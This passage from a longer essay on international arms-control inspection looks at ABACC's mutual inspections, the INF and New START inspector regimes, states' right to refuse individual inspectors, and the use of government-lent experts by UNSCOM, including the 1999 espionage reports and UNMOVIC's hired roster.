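The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, has worked on this principle since the early 1990s. Both countries had developed uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. In *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s, Marzo gave an insider's account of how the agency began. The two governments had opened their enrichment plants to each other's delegations in the late 1980s. The technical staff who drafted the inspection system in 1990 expected each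 country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, without a new organisation.

The resulting agency is balanced between the two countries in almost every part. Its governing Commission has two members from each country. At the time of the talk, the Secretariat had one Argentine and one Brazilian officer for each area of work, and the two countries' senior officers alternated each year as Secretary General.

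The roughly 70 inspectors, about 35 from each country, were not permanent staff, and many worked in reactors, fuel plants or enrichment facilities at home. The governments suggested names and the Commission approved a list. Half the Commission came from the country that would receive the inspectors, so each government presumably had some say over which of the other's inspectors were listed. But the Secretariat chose who from the list went on each inspection.

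The Secretariat tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who checked the books and measured the material, with an engineer who knew that kind of plant and looked for undeclared design changes. In 1995 the inspectors worked 1,489 days for ABACC, 683 of them at the facilities. That comes to about 21 days a year for each person on the list, so an inspector's career remained almost entirely in her own country. These people were badly placed to be independent by Hammarskjöld's standard, but ABACC did not need them to be, because an Argentine engineer's loyalty to Argentina gave her a reason to look hard at a Brazilian plant.

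ABACC describes having Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other's countries as a way to keep the results impartial, and the arrangement has lasted. ABACC (2017) reported 110 inspections and 806 inspector-days in 2015. The agency still has close links with the national authorities. It held its October 2026 course for ten new Argentine inspectors at the headquarters of Argentina's nuclear regulator (ABACC 2026).

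Two neighbours that inspect each other could agree to overlook each other's secrets, and a third country would have no way to know. The IAEA therefore inspects the same facilities under an agreement among Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, in force since 1994. The agreement requires the two agencies to reach independent conclusions and also to avoid duplicating work, and Marzo found these requirements hard to reconcile. Five or six inspectors sometimes turned up at a very small laboratory that held a few kilograms of nuclear material. He thought this wasteful, and for Argentina and Brazil it probably was, but the IAEA's visits gave other countries a check that did not depend on trusting either rival.

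### American and Russian inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union had much less goodwill between them. Their INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them. Each side gave the other lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors. The other side had 20 days to review them, and anyone it rejected came off the list.

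New START, the 2010 treaty that capped long-range nuclear weapons, also let each side review the other's list of inspectors. Once a side had accepted an inspector, it could have her removed for misconduct, such as breaking the inspection rules or committing a crime on its territory. This made removal harder to justify than at the IAEA, where a state can withdraw its acceptance of an inspector at any time without giving a reason.

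The threat of retaliation was probably the stronger restraint. If Moscow had struck forty Americans off the list, Washington could have struck off forty Russians the same week. A state that refuses an IAEA inspector doesn't face this risk, because it sends no inspectors of its own that the IAEA could refuse in return.

Much of the inspectors' work was measuring and counting, so an American and a Russian could agree on the results even if they distrusted each other completely. Under the INF Treaty, Americans lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked whether anything large enough to be a banned missile came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under New START, a visiting team could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts had put under covers to hide the design.

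The INF Treaty ended in a dispute that inspectors could not settle by counting missiles. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it, and inspectors cannot determine a missile's range by examining its exterior. The treaty had no neutral body that could rule on the matter, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

New START also ended when it expired on 5 February 2026. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* describes its inspections as a mandatory system of 18 on-site visits a year, but none had taken place for almost six years. The two governments suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Hungarian institute HIIA's *The Potential Extension of New START*. When the United States sought to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western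 sanctions, closed airspace and visa problems kept its inspectors from reaching American bases on equal terms. The United States denied this. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

The remaining limits are informal. Russia offered to keep to the main ones for another year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. The United States gave no formal answer. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, quotes the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, as saying that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they pledged dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, as Hilotin (2026) reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, but that is still a long way from letting inspectors back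 into missile bases.

Reciprocity can therefore protect an inspection system but can also cause its collapse. Neither side had much reason to refuse individual inspectors while both could inspect each other. Once one side believed that its own inspectors could not travel, it had a reason to keep out all of the other side's inspectors.

### The limits of paired inspection

The successful cases had two parties with similar expertise. ABACC could send an enrichment engineer to inspect an enrichment plant because Brazil and Argentina both had such engineers. Portugal, which has never had a nuclear power station, could not supply 35 of them. If it were paired with Brazil, its inspectors would mostly have to believe what their hosts told them, while Brazil's inspectors would learn a good deal about Portugal. Portugal could hire foreign specialists, but it would then have to consider where their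 loyalties lay, a problem that paired inspection is supposed to avoid.

Having rivals inspect each other quickly becomes difficult as more states join. Two states form one pair, five form ten, and the 190 states under IAEA safeguards would form 17,955, most of which have no particular reason to inspect each other. States could choose only the pairs that matter, but someone would have to decide which rivalries qualify, and a state with many rivals would receive far more inspectors than a state with one.

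Mutual inspection can be awkward even with only three parties. If two of them are allies, the third faces two teams that may share what they learn, and has to divide its own inspectors between two countries. If one ally refuses those inspectors, the third party can shut out that ally's team in return, but the other ally's team is still inside and can pass on what it sees.

Equal access is also hard to arrange when the parties have different amounts to reveal. If one state has 50 missile sites and another has five, and each makes five visits a year, the first can see all of its rival's sites while the second sees only a tenth. If visits are instead proportional to the number of sites, the first state must receive ten times as many inspections as it makes. Some imbalance is tolerable. ABACC lists 51 facilities in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, and under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed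 more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But both countries in each pair had something substantial to show, and both wanted to see what the other had.

In the same speech in which he proposed three secretaries, Khrushchev rejected inspections without disarmament as "an international espionage system", arguing that they would show an aggressor the quantity, quality and location of the other side's weapons. The Soviet Union was then the weaker side, and inspectors would have found that it had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. Mutual inspection would have been formally equal, but Moscow would have lost much more than Washington because uncertainty about its arsenal was useful to it.

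China may now see itself in a similar position. Straight Arrow News puts China's arsenal at possibly more than 1,000 warheads by 2035, whereas New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. Liang reports that in February 2026 China refused to join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage, saying the two larger powers had "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. A smaller force depends more on keeping its location secret, so the right to send inspectors abroad may be worth less to a state with such a force than the right to decide who comes in.

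## The case for the inspected state's right to refuse

Most inspected states will never send out a team of their own, and refusal is their only control over individual inspectors. Defenders of the right argue that a government that lets a foreigner into an enrichment plant or a drug company's laboratory will bear the loss if she turns out to be a spy, so it should be able to turn her away beforehand. They do not usually claim that most inspectors are spies.

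### Secrets, immunity and vetting

Suppose a government has to decide whether to admit an inspector, Ana Duarte, to a sensitive plant. If a local engineer wanted to work there, officials might check her debts, relatives and past employers. The government cannot do this with Duarte, and it has no right to interview her. It can only compare her name with what its own intelligence services know, and then accept or refuse her.

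Once an OPCW inspector arrives, her immunity keeps the police from arresting her or going through her papers. Host states face the same problem with diplomats, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 gives them a similar remedy by letting them declare any diplomat unwelcome at any time without explaining why. A defender of refusals can reasonably ask why it should be harder to turn away an inspector, who enters places that no ambassador sees. One answer is that a state that expels a diplomat usually has one of its own expelled in return, while a state that refuses an inspector often faces no consequences.

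The possible losses are also commercial. When the US Senate debated the *Chemical Weapons Convention* in April 1997, opponents put into the Congressional Record (1997) a newspaper column which argued that drug companies spent an average of 12 years and some $350 million on each new product, and that a single visit by a trained intelligence officer could wipe out much of the advantage they had paid for. The column also predicted that the inspectors would "likely as not" be on loan from foreign commercial espionage organisations. That prediction was exaggerated, since the OPCW hires its own inspectors, but one spy among them would be enough for a company to lose a product.

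Some of the treaty's American supporters gave other governments a further reason to be careful. The White House quoted a former head of the CIA, James Woolsey, who had called the convention "a new tool to add to our collection tool kit". A senator who favoured the treaty quoted Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a member of the President's intelligence advisory board, in a speech in the Congressional Record for 23 April. Zumwalt expected that the opportunity to inspect would provide information the United States could compare with what its intelligence agencies collected. Both men may have meant only what the treaty would lawfully produce, such as declarations by other states, but a foreign official who read their remarks could reasonably have looked more closely at the Americans on the OPCW's list.

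### What governments get and give in return

The right to refuse may also increase inspectors' access, because a government that can exclude the few people it fears may let the others see more.

This claim depends on how much refusals weaken the inspection team. Suppose a government would open 12 buildings if it could refuse inspectors and only eight if it could not. If its refusals make each visit a quarter less likely to uncover a violation, visiting 12 buildings with the weaker team is about as useful as visiting nine with the full one, so the inspectorate gains by allowing refusals. If they halve the chance, the 12 visits are only as useful as six, and the inspectorate loses. The two arrangements are equal when refusals reduce the chance by a third. This calculation treats all buildings as equally important, though, and a government with something to hide would keep the important one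 closed in either case.

The history of the rules fits this argument fairly well. The IAEA's Statute required the Agency to consult a state about its inspectors, and the later model safeguards agreement required the state's consent. Between the two, the Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly expanded what inspectors had to check, to include all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. When governments negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971, West Germany and Japan, which had large civil nuclear industries, worried about losing commercial secrets. The paragraph that gives the state its right of refusal also requires the Agency to arrange inspectors' visits so as to protect industrial secrets. Other paragraphs allow the Agency to request only the minimum information it needs, and allow a state to require that inspectors examine its most sensitive designs on its own premises.

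The Additional Protocol of 1997 fits the theory less well, because it gave the Agency much more access while also making it easier to designate inspectors. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace it to the discovery that Iraq had run part of its secret weapons programme in buildings next door to ones the Agency was inspecting. They conclude that governments were able to agree only by reducing the cost and burden of the new measures. For instance, the Agency had proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that it verify the reports, but the Protocol requires states to report only exports, with no systematic verification. They also credit American leadership, alarm about Iraq and North Korea, and the willingness of the nuclear powers to accept some of the measures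 themselves. They do not list a say over inspectors among the things that made agreement possible.

Governments still kept the right to object, although silence now counted as consent. The negotiators of the chemical convention, signed in January 1993, had similarly accepted challenge inspections but kept the right to refuse an inspector in advance. Governments seem to have cared more about having a veto than about how easy it was to use.

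The Iraqi case supports the defenders in another way. Inspectors were already on the site but had no right to enter the building next door. If a state will open that building only in return for a say over who the inspectors are, the exchange may well be worthwhile.

### Refusals by the United States

States that are not under suspicion also want this right. The United States has written it into law twice, and in 1997 its Senate considered going much further.

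The Senate considered 33 conditions on joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Condition 31 would have required the government to reject every inspector from a country that had supported terrorism or violated American non-proliferation law. Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota said in a speech in the Congressional Record that the treaty's right to refuse particular inspectors did not go far enough. He wanted a standing policy against inspectors from "terrorist states like Iran", and he thought the United States was justified in suspecting them of wanting classified or business secrets.

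The opponents of condition 31 accepted the right to refuse inspectors. The senator who quoted Zumwalt pointed out that the United States could already reject individual inspectors, as a defence lawyer can dismiss a prospective juror without giving a reason. He thought a blanket ban would miss known spies from countries not on the list. He also expected other states to respond by refusing all American inspectors, which would defeat one of the main US aims in joining.

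Senator Paul Wellstone, also of Minnesota, added the better argument that the ban would have kept out Chinese inspectors even when it served American security to let them see for themselves that the United States was not cheating. China would presumably believe a Chinese inspector more readily than a Canadian one, so refusing Chinese inspectors would make it harder for the United States to reassure China.

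The resolution that the Senate approved by 74 votes to 26 contained 28 conditions and left out all five disputed ones, including Condition 31. Clinton (1997) welcomed the vote in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Congress then required the President, when deciding whether to object to an individual inspector, to give "great weight" to certain concerns. Under the 1998 law that carries out the convention (U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), these are a reasonable belief that the inspector has belonged to a terrorist group, has done something that would be a felony under American law, or would endanger the country's security or economic well-being. The last ground is broad enough to cover almost anyone who understands a valuable industrial process. No court may review the President's objection, even if he makes it on other grounds.

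The same law requires an FBI agent to accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. It also bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, presumably so that companies need not fear that the visit will be used as a pollution inspection.

In 2006 Congress did adopt a ban by nationality, this time for IAEA inspectors. The law that carries out the Additional Protocol bars nationals of any country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism from entering the United States to inspect for the Agency. The ban covers a narrower category than condition 31, but the President does not judge each case individually. An Iranian physicist who had fled the government in Tehran would apparently be barred for as long as she kept her Iranian nationality.

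This ban protects less than it might seem to. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States can keep inspectors out of particular sites as well as refuse individual inspectors, and a finding in the U.S. Code states that it will not allow any inspection of locations of direct national security significance. American officials must also accompany IAEA inspectors at all times, and the President must have the security risks at inspected sites assessed at least every five years. A state without nuclear weapons has promised to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection and cannot exclude sites so freely. By the defenders' reasoning, Japan or Brazil therefore has a stronger claim than the United States to a say in who inspects it.

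There seem to be no published totals of refusals, of states that exclude whole nationalities, or of late visas, so it is hard to establish how often states in good standing refuse inspectors. The model safeguards agreement may be part of the reason, since it forbids the Agency to publish what it learns in carrying out an agreement, apart from summaries that the Board and the states concerned approve. The American laws are good evidence of what a leading supporter of inspections wants to be able to do, but not of how many inspectors it has turned away.

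### Which refusals are defensible

The comparison with jurors is useful partly because it shows how few limits the rules place on refusing inspectors. American courts limit how many jurors a lawyer can dismiss without giving a reason, and do not allow dismissals on grounds of race. Lawyers must make these dismissals before the trial, and cannot remove jurors halfway through because they seem unconvinced. Jurors are also easier to replace than inspectors, since they need no special knowledge.

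Refusing a person is easier to defend than refusing a nationality. If a Portuguese inspector worked until last year for a competitor of the plant she is about to inspect, the owner has good reason to object, and another Portuguese inspector could take her place. Refusing all Portuguese inspectors would exclude people the inspected state knows nothing bad about, and would still let in a Spaniard who was working for the Portuguese government. Nationality is some evidence of risk, because a home state can put pressure on an official's family or offer her a job later. A small country without much of an intelligence service may have little else to go on, but the United States has the means to find out more about individual inspectors.

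It is not clear that a state should have to give reasons for refusing an inspector. A government may know from a secret source that an inspector has passed documents to a foreign intelligence service, and explaining the refusal could expose the source. Giving the reason publicly could also ruin an innocent person's career. But a right to withhold reasons also lets a state hide bad motives. The state could give its reasons in confidence to the head of the organisation, who could then at least tell whether several refusals had the same cause. Neither the IAEA's rules nor the OPCW's require this.

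Timing is probably an outsider's best guide to motive. A government that objects to Duarte when it first sees her name can't be reacting to anything she found. If it withdraws her designation two weeks after she reports a discrepancy in its records, it may still have a good reason, such as a leak it has traced to her. But it then has to show that, and an organisation could fairly ask to keep her on that inquiry until someone had looked into the complaint.

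Even a refusal with a poor motive does little harm if an equally skilled colleague is available, and the inspectorate has some control over that. If it has four specialists in a process, it can manage without one of them, but if it has only one, even an honest refusal stops the work. Training a second specialist costs money, but it also makes refusals less tempting, because a state gains little by removing an inspector if someone just as good arrives the following month.

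### Removing the inspector who understands most

Critics object that the right lets a state remove the inspectors who understand its programme best. A dishonest government most wants to be rid of the inspector who knows which valve is in the wrong place. Other inspectors will notice too, and if Duarte loses access to a country for asking hard questions, a colleague who wants to keep his own access may ask easier ones. The UN's founders feared the same indirect pressure from home states when they refused them a veto over hiring, but here it comes from the inspected state.

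Defenders reply that the governing board can act if a state abuses the right. For the IAEA, this reply depends on the sentence about repeated refusals. A state that refused nine inspectors of ordinary skill would meet that description more easily than a state that refused only the one who understood its centrifuges, although the single refusal could do far more damage. The OPCW's broader rule avoids this problem because it does not require refusals to be repeated.

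The same paragraph of the IAEA's model agreement opens with a stronger requirement, that the state take the steps necessary to ensure that inspectors can "effectively discharge their functions". The Agency could argue that a state violates this requirement when it refuses every expert on one process, even if each refusal is lawful on its own. The state would answer that the consent rule is more specific and has no exception for experts. Either side could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would bind both, but the arbitrators could easily take longer to decide than the state would need to clear out a building.

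The governments on the board may also be reluctant to narrow the right to refuse, because they have it too. An American delegate who condemned another state for excluding a nationality could expect someone to cite the 2006 law.

The board cannot force a state to accept a particular inspector, so its best response may be to make her absence count against the state. It could ask the Director General to report which questions the remaining inspectors could not settle, and keep those questions open. That would give an honest state a good reason to let her back in, but a state that had diverted material would probably still prefer to leave the questions unanswered.

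## The case for experts lent by governments, and its trial in Iraq

If a state refuses a specialist, the inspectorate needs another one to send, and in some fields there are very few to hire. Anyone who has made nerve agent by the tonne almost certainly did it for a government, and may well still work for one. Supporters of secondment argue that a verification body should borrow such people from governments, because otherwise it will mostly have to do without them.

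The United Nations has twice recruited inspectors to look for banned weapons in Iraq, the second time for the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review of both efforts, reports that few people have hands-on experience of producing chemical and biological weapons, and that they come from very few states. Both inspectorates also struggled to find munitions specialists, missile engineers and experts on fermenters, the vessels in which a factory grows bacteria. A civilian chemist could learn to recognise a nerve agent plant, but would not know from civilian work how to keep one running when half the pumps have corroded.

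Some skills hardly exist outside intelligence services. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined the first inspectorate in 1991 and needed people who could read photographs from spy planes. He told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that the UN had no such people, so he had to ask governments, whose photo analysts worked for civilian or military intelligence. Charles Duelfer, the inspectorate's American deputy head, defended the practice to the New York Times: "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts" (Crossette 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*).

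Borrowing experts is also quick and cheap. A government can send an employee to New York next week and keep paying her, while an international organisation has to create a post, advertise it and persuade someone to give up a job and perhaps a pension. The lent expert can also ring former colleagues for help. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001) drew on about three years as a British member of the first inspectorate's advisory commission. He expected intelligence analysts to keep links with their old services, and thought this could bring in new information. Hammarskjöld objected to secondment because of much the same ties.

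### An inspectorate without a budget

The first inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), borrowed almost all its experts from governments. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find them and see that they were destroyed, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months, and many people expected the job to take a year at most.

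The Council gave UNSCOM the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time, but no budget. In October 1991 its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, reported that he had no assured funds and could offer only short-term posts, which ruled out hiring a career staff.

In *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (Krasno, 2001), Ewen Buchanan, who joined UNSCOM in 1995, described how it was staffed and funded. UNSCOM had asked the British Foreign Office for a candidate, and the Foreign Office offered him the job and paid his salary. Governments paid the other professional staff too. The UN paid the secretaries, accountants and travel clerks, and gave inspectors about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs in Iraq. Britain provided computers, France protective suits and Germany helicopters. UNSCOM also received roughly $60 million from Iraqi assets frozen in the United States. When that money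 ran out after three or four years, UNSCOM relied mainly on donations from the Gulf states.

Buchanan thought the system had advantages. Under the UN's purchasing rules, an office could wait six months for a photocopier, but a government could deliver computers the next day. If UNSCOM needed a photo interpreter for six months, it asked a government for one.

He also acknowledged a bias towards "western Anglo-Saxon teams". Those governments had the experts and were willing to lend them, while many others said they had none, or could not spare or afford them. China began to offer experts only after the Australian diplomat Richard Butler succeeded Ekeus in July 1997. This bias could arise without anyone planning it, because an organisation that relies on free staff will get most of them from rich countries with a strong interest in its work.

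UNSCOM's lack of a budget explains its use of lent experts better in its early years than in its last ones. In 1996 Iraq began selling oil under UN supervision, and UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds. Iraq could at first sell about $2 billion of oil every six months, which gave UNSCOM about $16 million in that time, roughly enough to cover its cash costs. The Council later let Iraq sell more, and UNSCOM's income rose well above its spending. It could then pay for aircraft that governments had been lending it, but it still borrowed most of its experts. By then the shortage of specialists, and perhaps habit, was probably a bigger reason for borrowing them than a lack of money.

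### What the lent experts achieved

UNSCOM destroyed a great many weapons with this staff. *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports the conclusions of a panel the Security Council had asked to review disarmament in Iraq. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported. It had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, over 600 tonnes of chemical agent and about 4,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it. It had also exposed a biological weapons programme whose full existence Iraq had hidden until 1995, and had the main factory destroyed. Hatt notes that UNSCOM destroyed more than the coalition's bombing did in the 1991 war.

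The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone. It was not fully independent, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, as Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. But the panel also listed issues that UNSCOM had failed to settle. Iraq had not accounted for 550 shells filled with mustard agent or for 500 bombs of one type, and its description of the biological programme still had serious gaps.

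UNMOVIC's review says that many countries lent UNSCOM their very best experts in the early years and less experienced ones later. It does not explain the decline. One possible reason is that the head of a weapons laboratory might lend his best chemist for a few months in an emergency, but be less willing to do so in the sixth year of a job that was supposed to take one year.

UNSCOM also could not count on getting the same person twice. When it returned to a factory, the inspectors it sent were often new to the case and spent much of their time learning about the site and the Iraqis who ran it. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain before a mission, and the others learned on the job. UNSCOM relied on a small core of experienced people for continuity. Secondment therefore gave it weapons expertise quickly, but was less good at building knowledge of Iraq.

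### The eavesdropping reports of 1999

Since 1991, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and it had barred American inspectors for a time in 1997. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the accusation was at least partly true. Inspections had already ended by then. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the staff left just before American and British air strikes in December. The newspaper reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return.

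American officials confirmed part of the story. They said the United States had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. UNSCOM wanted the messages because the units that guarded President Saddam Hussein were also moving weapons and documents to hide them from inspectors.

TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) gave a fuller account, based on interviews with intelligence and military officials. Ritter persuaded Israel's intelligence service to supply radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks. British analysts worked through the tapes, but 99 per cent of the conversations were useless. By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues feared that the Iraqis would search an inspector and find a scanner. In March 1998 agents of the US Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team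 and hid automatic devices. The devices sent the intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, where computers searched them for key words.

The new system made UNSCOM dependent on the NSA for the results. The Washington Post reported, according to a summary in Arms Control Today, that the Americans gave Butler and Duelfer the part about banned weapons and kept the rest. Officials admitted to TIME that the material could help them follow Saddam's security team and could provide details on possible bombing targets, though they said it helped only moderately. One asked whether they were supposed to stop listening when they heard something interesting.

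The officials denied having worked with UNSCOM to listen to Saddam's security units as part of an effort to overthrow him. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quotes them as calling the intelligence a by-product of the inspections.

On 2 March the Washington Post made a more serious allegation, reporting a second operation, which UNSCOM had not known about. In 1996 UNSCOM had installed equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer writes that, according to the Post's American sources, the technicians who installed and ran this equipment hid antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The interception had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that, according to the Post, these technicians were intelligence operatives, and that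 at least two others the American government had lent to run the camera system worked for the CIA.

The American government neither confirmed nor denied the second operation. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM, and that no intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had been used to change Iraq's regime. He would not say whether the United States had withheld information from UNSCOM. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all said they knew nothing of such an operation. Their statements are weak evidence against the report, because it said that UNSCOM had not been told.

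Annan's position in January had been more awkward. The Irish Times' *UNSCOM colluded with US* reported his confidants' claim that he was convinced Washington had used UNSCOM to penetrate the forces protecting Saddam. His spokesman rejected this on the day it appeared, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). "We have only rumours," he said, adding that Butler had categorically denied the allegations when Annan asked. The spokesman also said that Annan did not supervise UNSCOM's operations and that neither he nor his staff could see classified American intelligence, which left Annan poorly placed to know whether the rumours were true.

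Butler's public denial was broader. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes him as saying, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" This is hard to reconcile with what American officials confirmed the same week, unless "spying" excludes listening done to find weapons. Butler could reasonably have excluded it, and he said publicly that he had never authorised anyone to use UNSCOM as cover for other work, but by early 1998 the same signals were serving both purposes.

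Ritter drew the line in a similar place but thought that the Americans had crossed it. In his view, techniques associated with espionage were lawful as long as Ekeus controlled them and used them only for UNSCOM. Later, he told Frontline, "the United States took over the whole program." According to CBS News, he wrote in his book that the CIA had placed paramilitary officers on inspection teams, and that a team including nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. The New York Times, which had seen proofs of the book, noted that he did not prove all his claims. Ritter had resigned in anger at American policy and had a book to sell, but he had also helped to start the listening, so his account of its early years deserves more weight than his guess about the coup.

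### How much of this was due to secondment?

The confirmed operation depended more on who processed the signals than on who employed the inspectors. Even if every member of UNSCOM had been a career UN official, the Americans could have kept just as much information if the recordings had still gone to the NSA. The camera operation, if it took place as the Post described, depended directly on technicians lent by governments. Crossette reported that UNSCOM had no means of checking the people governments sent. The technicians who could have found a hidden antenna were apparently the ones who had installed it.

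Lent staff could also pass on information without any equipment. According to Krasno, Ekeus acknowledged in interviews that some of what inspectors learned might reach their governments. Buchanan called this "impossible to police", though he thought people had made too much of the spying and that this emphasis was unfair to the thousands who had done dangerous work honestly.

Some leaks helped Iraq rather than Washington. UNSCOM officials told Crossette that Iraq had received warnings of early inspections, apparently from Russians, until UNSCOM changed its procedures. Countries sympathetic to Iraq expected their experts to influence the work, but the experts usually had little success. In 1998 Russia and France added "political advisers" to the permanent staff, and colleagues of other nationalities believed the advisers were there to watch and influence the staff. UNSCOM therefore had some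 of the mix of nationalities that might keep a team honest, but staff from rival states can't notice when a colleague passes on information at an embassy in the evening.

### The Amorim panel's remedies

The Security Council's disarmament panel, chaired by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, reported in March 1999. It did not rule on the reports of spying, but several of its recommendations would have made such spying harder.

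The panel proposed that staff become international civil servants, bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter. The UN would employ people directly where practical, and would limit, but not ban, its use of cost-free staff. It would draw temporary inspectors, as far as possible, from a roster of specialists. The panel also asked for long-term, independent funding and more scientific analysis within the inspectorate, so that it would depend less on gifts.

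The panel wanted the intelligence relationship with governments to be "one-way only". A government could tell the inspectors about a suspicious building, but it would learn what they found there only through their reports to the Council. This rule addressed the confirmed eavesdropping more directly than new contracts could, because it would have prevented UNSCOM from sending raw recordings to the NSA.

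The rule could not prevent all disclosure, since the panel accepted that inspectors might have to talk to a government to clarify what it had told them. For example, an inspector who asks whether a tunnel has a second entrance reveals that she has found the first. The rule could also leave inspectors with recordings they could not decode. UNSCOM had turned to the NSA partly because people could not process the tapes fast enough, and no international organisation had computers comparable to the NSA's.

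### UNMOVIC's hired staff

The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. Russia opposed any role for UNSCOM's personnel in setting up the new body and resisted the nomination of Ekeus to lead it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one of the main reasons Iraq and Russia rejected him seems to have been his detailed knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes, which his supporters cited in his favour. The post went to Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA.

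Blix's headquarters staff had fixed-term UN contracts. UNMOVIC also built a roster of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries who could join an inspection at short notice. They became UN staff on short-term contracts for the length of the inspection. According to Trevor Findlay's review *Looking Back* in Arms Control Today, the roster later had 383 experts, 33 of whom were on the staff in New York. UNMOVIC still borrowed a few people, such as medical and communications staff.

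The roster removes part of the case for secondment. A fermenter expert could keep her job, train for several weeks, and go to Iraq only when a team needed her, so the UN did not have to offer a career to someone it needed for 20 days a year. Blix could also choose her himself, whereas UNSCOM had to take whomever a government offered. But if she would return to a government laboratory afterwards, Hammarskjöld's worry about an inspector's next job still applied.

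UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff on the new terms. It therefore began with people who had learned about Iraq while governments selected, paid and lent them. It also inherited UNSCOM's archives. A new organisation that copied only UNMOVIC's contracts would have no such staff or archives.

The two inspectorates differed in much more than their contracts:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
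|---|---|---|
| Who paid the experts | Mostly their governments | The UN, with few exceptions |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Time to prepare | Weeks | At least two years |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then oil revenue | Oil revenue from the start |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Many bought commercially |
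| Time inspecting | More than seven years | Under four months |
| Iraq's remaining weapons | Large stocks and hidden programmes | Very few |

### What UNMOVIC gained and lost

In its own review, UNMOVIC favoured its system of hiring. It thought that even the best lent experts had created the impression that their first loyalty was to their governments. Because its teams included a wider range of nationalities, Iraq could no longer accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. Colleagues from countries without weapons programmes could also question the specialists' judgement. UNMOVIC could use the roster to look for skills it lacked, and team members could train together before they entered Iraq.

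The main drawback was a loss of experience. The review describes UNMOVIC as giving more weight to geographic spread than UNSCOM, while still seeking expertise. It does not claim that the hired experts were better than those governments had lent in 1991. The roster reduced but did not end the shortage of specialists, and UNMOVIC never had enough interpreters who understood both the technology and Iraqi technical slang.

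The division of work within UNMOVIC also caused problems. UNSCOM's experts had been so busy inspecting that they had little time to study what they had collected, so UNMOVIC gave inspection and analysis to separate divisions and planned to rotate people between them. Once inspections began, the divisions competed for the same few experienced people in what the review calls a "tug of war", one wanting them to lead teams in Iraq and the other to write reports for the Council. The competition might have eased with time as people on the roster gained experience.

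Even with its own staff, UNMOVIC still depended on governments. American and French aircraft photographed Iraq for it at no cost, and a member state helped to provide the encryption for its messages. According to the review, the priority was to keep Iraq from reading them, and protection against the countries best at breaking codes was less essential. This was probably sensible, since the UN could hardly have built a stronger system cheaply. But it left a possible gap in the one-way rule, because a powerful government might not need an informant on the staff if it could read the staff's messages.

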